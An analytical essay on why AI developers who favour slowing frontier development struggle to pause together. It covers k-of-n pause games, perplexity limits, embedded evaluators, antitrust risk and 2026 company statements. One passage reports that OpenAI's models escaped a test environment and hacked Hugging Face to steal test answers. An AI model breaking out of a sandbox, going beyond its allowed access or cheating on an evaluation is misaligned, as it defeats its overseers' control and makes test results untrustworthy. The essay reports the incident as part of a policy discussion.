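Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are small because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. A company can therefore count as a participant in a pause and still add very little delay.

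### When fewer developers may be enough

A pause can also give the leader time for safety work. The number of developers who must pause then depends on how long the work takes. In the five-developer example, the leader can spend three weeks on safety and still be first, even if no one else agrees to pause. If the leader needs three months, the second and third developers have to pause too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models more reliable and easier to understand. None of the lags above is that long, but the leader might not have to stay in front. If it published its safety methods and its rivals adopted them, one developer's work could protect everyone, provided it was finished before anyone built the dangerous system.

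One developer may also be enough to start a norm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in those practices. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and a rival gives up much less by adopting a practice that helps with hiring than it would by pausing. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slower progress instead. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set an example also encourages its rivals to race.

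In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading developer stop its frontier training runs and resume them if the others do not follow. During the pause, its staff would work on safety research and products. The developer could define the pause to suit its own teams, without first negotiating a definition with its rivals. In these games, such a plan is a partial refund, which lowers the tipping point but does not remove it.

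One developer can start Irving's plan, but it will last only if others follow, and somebody has to judge whether they are following. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, and therefore doubts that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to obtain than a pause itself. A developer deciding when to give up on the plan would face the same difficulty.

### Who has to take part

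Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause. It thinks a pause by one company would be much less useful, because it would mainly change which company is in front.

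Anthropic does not name the other developers, but Fortune (2026) presumes that they include OpenAI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement but thinks the United States could start alone. The government could, for example, require AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. Such a law turns several players into one. If the first four of the five developers were American and the slowest were Chinese, a single government could gain eight months without the four companies having to trust one another.

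The group argues that this would not simply give China the lead. China might choose to slow down too, it would have weaker American models to learn from or steal, and the United States could speed up again if China came close. Even so, the group estimates that acting alone would provide about a year of extra time at most, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

Amodei's plan also widens in steps, from commitments by one company to coordination among companies in democracies and then to a global agreement, though not strictly in that order. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's view that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees with it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require China's participation. Amodei and Lifland give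 fairly close estimates of the lead, so they differ mainly on how much time safety work needs.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interprets Anthropic's condition for a pause as requiring both the United States and China to take part. It argues that even a pause by both countries' leading companies would not be enough, because thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups also develop AI, and no agreement could cover them all or rule out secret work.

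This objection is decisive against a permanent pause, since any holdout that keeps advancing will eventually reach the dangerous level. Whether it defeats a temporary pause depends on how far behind the holdouts are. A start-up three years behind cannot spoil a one-year pause unless it speeds up a great deal. Open-weight models make speeding up easier, because a start-up with enough computing power can begin from a model only months behind the leader.

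Fewer developers would have to stop at once under a common limit on capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses such a limit, proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

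Suppose the five developers set the limit at the leader's present level. The leader would have to stop immediately, the second developer after a month and the slowest after eight months. A six-month limit would expire before the slowest developer reached it, so that developer would have no reason to refuse. The leader would give up the most and lose its lead. Larsen and colleagues think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture advances made after pretraining.

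### When nobody knows how many are needed

Developers may not know k, because experts disagree about how long a delay is needed. Suppose the required delay is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 months. In the five-developer example, k is then equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5.

Suppose first that the developers are interchangeable, as in the original k-of-n game, and that the benefit is worth 1 to each. If all five hold back, they are sure to get the benefit. If one races, the remaining four are enough in two cases out of three. Racing therefore lowers that developer's expected benefit by a third, so full restraint holds only if each developer gives up less than 1/3 by holding back. If the developers knew that k was 5, full restraint could hold as long as each gave up less than 1. The dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game works the same way.

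At a cost of 0.4, every developer races, whatever it expects of the others, although all five would get 0.6 each by holding back. At a cost of 0.2, full restraint is an equilibrium when k may be 3, 4 or 5, because each developer wants to hold back if the other four do. With this uncertainty, the five don't have to settle which two could keep racing, as they would if k were known to be 3. But they need more trust to reach full restraint. The tipping point is about 0.44, compared with 0.24 when k is known to be 3.

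The developers' different lags change what each of them would forfeit by leaving a pause that all five had joined.

| Developer that resumes work | Delay that remains | Chance that it is enough | Share of the benefit forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | None | 0 | All |
| 1 month behind | 1 month | 0 | All |
| 2 months behind | 2 months | 0 | All |
| 4 months behind | 4 months | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 months behind | 8 months | 2/3 | 1/3 |

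The limit of a third therefore applies only to the slowest developer. That developer may have the most to gain from racing, because it could overtake the other four if they paused for long enough.

A prize for racing makes the limit much stricter. When the threshold was known, a pivotal developer held back if the risk r was at least t/(W + t), where W is the value of mutual restraint and t is the prize. Now the slowest developer's defection causes a shortfall only one time in three, so r has to be three times as high. If W is 1 and t is 0.2, the risk needed rises from 17% to 50%. If t is 0.5, it rises from 33% to 100%, so the slowest developer will hold back only if it believes that a shortfall makes disaster certain.

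## What keeps AI developers who favour a slowdown from pausing together?

In 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. Two of the companies separately halted or delayed some of their own training. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that in early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. They still disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down, and they had no joint commitment to pause.

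### What the developers said and did in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design and build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

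On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy analyst who had spoken to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz roughly estimates that 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's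 AI staff signed, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

Musk changed his position on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks.

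On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said the company would postpone the work further if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed two safety principles for the whole industry (InfoQ, 2026, *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*).

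### Fear of pausing in vain

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors and achieve nothing. The July statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, asked all AI developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each developer's doubt that the others would follow.

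Developers would also have kept going if they had seen no need to stop. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own in 2026, so fear does not prevent every pause by a single company. But OpenAI was dealing with a security failure, and Anthropic wanted to protect its model from theft. A company might pause for such reasons even if it expected no rival to follow, so neither case shows whether either company would accept a longer pause for everyone's benefit.

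### What a holdout could gain

A developer that kept going during a joint pause could hope to attract customers and investors from those that stopped. No joint pause has taken place, so nobody has seen how much a holdout would gain, and the evidence concerns only how much is at stake. According to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), many observers in September expected Anthropic to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Global markets dipped on the first trading day after the four leaders endorsed a slowdown.

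Anthropic went public in November, so its managers now also answer to outside shareholders. This may weaken their restraint, just as acting for others weakened restraint in Milinski and colleagues' experiment. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Of the holdouts, Amodei worries most about Chinese developers. He wrote that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts.

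### Checking that others have stopped

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. An early test suggests they can measure a company's pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If companies let evaluators share their findings, this could also shorten the delay in detection that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

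However, METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied, and evaluators can inspect only companies that let them in. Rivals must also trust the evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but does accept free use of the companies' models. Olson reports that sceptics object to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

A company may not know what its own models are doing. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. If AI systems take over more of the research, a company's assurance that it has stopped will be less reliable.

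### Agreeing when to pause

The proposed common limit on perplexity is more specific than the July statement, which says only that the world "may need" the option to buy time. Pachocki (2026) supported the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by publishing OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures too, but listed three drawbacks of such a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, so developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Another is that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) illustrates the first drawback with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o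 and o3, which did about equally well in pretraining but later scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the same of closed models, but if it were true of them, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

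Even when a company sets its own trigger for pausing, it can be unclear whether that trigger has been met. OpenAI's safety policy names a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

With a shared limit, developers would at least know what counts as breaking an agreement. A developer could still believe that one small step past the limit was harmless, because the limit would not show where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, a similar doubt led players to break most of their pledges.

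### Antitrust law

A joint pause might also be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

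Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but in an antitrust case they also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence, because the US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competing on price would endanger the public. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damages.

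The problem was already familiar in 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *Coordinated Pausing*. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until everyone had met certain safety standards. Each of the proposal's four versions seems to carry a different legal risk under Felstead's analysis.

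| Version | How a pause begins | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Small |
| Agreement | Developers act on conditions they have set together | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that tests every developer's models calls for a pause | Lower, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Law | A statute requires it | Largely disappears |

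Pachocki's proposal resembles the voluntary version, since each company would adopt the limits on its own. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, while Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because a company can lawfully slow itself down but takes a legal risk if it makes a binding agreement with its rivals to do so.

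### The US government's position

Congress could remove that risk by requiring a pause under set conditions, and competition authorities could reduce it by issuing guidance. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and explains that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. White House adviser David Sacks has dismissed calls for regulation as "regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape the rules to their own advantage.

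In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Either company would risk falling behind the other if it slowed down alone, and they would risk an antitrust case if they agreed to slow down together.

The administration does not oppose every restriction. In the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The suspensions and the delay show that the government can act quickly against a particular model, but withdrawing a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one.

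### What public endorsements show

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Each company can now see that senior people at its rivals share its concern, and knows that the rivals can see the same. This could help if the game is a stag hunt.

Even a company that plans to race benefits if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to endorse a slowdown. An endorsement is informative only if companies that would pause are more likely to make it than companies that would not.

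In the original five-company example, the tipping point for each rival's chance of pausing was 24%. Suppose the companies initially estimate that chance at 20%. Suppose also that every company willing to pause endorses a slowdown, but so do 90% of the unwilling ones. If all the rivals endorse a slowdown, the estimate rises only to 22%, and everyone still races. Now suppose half of the willing companies would take a costly first step, but only 10% of the unwilling ones would. If all the rivals take that step, the estimate rises to 56%, well past the tipping point.

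A statement is also harder to fake if it names a trigger in advance and outsiders can check whether the company has kept its word. By these standards, the steps taken in late 2026 are more informative than the earlier ones.

| Statement or step | Named trigger | Outside check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June call | None | Anthropic says a pause would need one | Little |
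| July employee statement | None | Asks for tools to be developed | Little |
| OpenAI's training pause | None, it followed a breach | None reported | Lost training time |
| September endorsements | None | Two companies promise embedded evaluators | Some loss of secrecy |
| Publication of perplexity figures | Proposed | Companies report their own figures | Rivals learn where they stand |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard of security and alignment | Embedded evaluators could check | At least six weeks |
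| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Completion of each new frontier model | Embedded evaluators could check | 14 days of use in research per model |

METR found that Anthropic had sped up compared with a year earlier, but the review ended only about six weeks after Amodei's September essay. That was too early to tell whether the company would follow its own advice, so the finding does not show that the essay was empty talk.

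Some people doubt the November delay as well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The transfer of more than 100 employees is harder to explain this way. It would be stronger evidence if evaluators confirmed that those employees stayed on safety work after January.

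A developer gives up less by making a conditional commitment than by pausing, but Anthropic's commitments are vague. In June it said that it expected to join a verified pause, but it did not promise to. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but in the same passage he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. A rival would struggle to predict from these statements when Anthropic would pause. A more useful commitment would specify which developers must pause, what would trigger the pause and who would judge whether the trigger had been met. However, the more precisely companies tie their promises to one another, the more those promises look like an agreement under antitrust law.

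### Objections to a joint pause

Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading AI companies could preserve their lead. Fudan University points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before its June call. Amodei's own case for coordinated pacing gives these critics some support, because he says it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Willison (2026) quotes a different proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in which the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it.

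This objection applies mainly to rules that stop followers where they are, since a shared limit on capability would let them catch up. Anthropic's wait also goes a small way towards Howard's proposal, though it lasts only 14 days and does not give anyone else the model. Felstead favours a narrow legal route for safety agreements but accepts that it would need conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

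Another objection is that a pause would help less cautious rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Such a company would make things worse by stopping alone, but a joint pause that included the rival would avoid the problem. Felstead adds that every developer may think itself more careful than the rest. They cannot all be right, but they will all keep going as long as they believe it.

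A pause that left out Chinese developers would still face this objection once it lasted longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and Amodei supports export controls for this purpose. Amodei also argues that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. His argument is more plausible for a modest slowdown than for the many years Lifland thinks safety may require.

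The remaining objection is that people would lose too much by waiting. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people who are ill now, even a short delay could be fatal. But a disaster could destroy the same benefits for everyone. Suppose a one-year pause would reduce the chance of losing everything from 10% to 9%. The pause is then worthwhile if the delay loses less than about 1.1% of the total value at stake. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think a year's delay would lose much more than that, while someone who also counts many future generations may think it would lose far less. If developers did nothing useful with the year and the risk stayed at 10%, the pause would not justify any loss.
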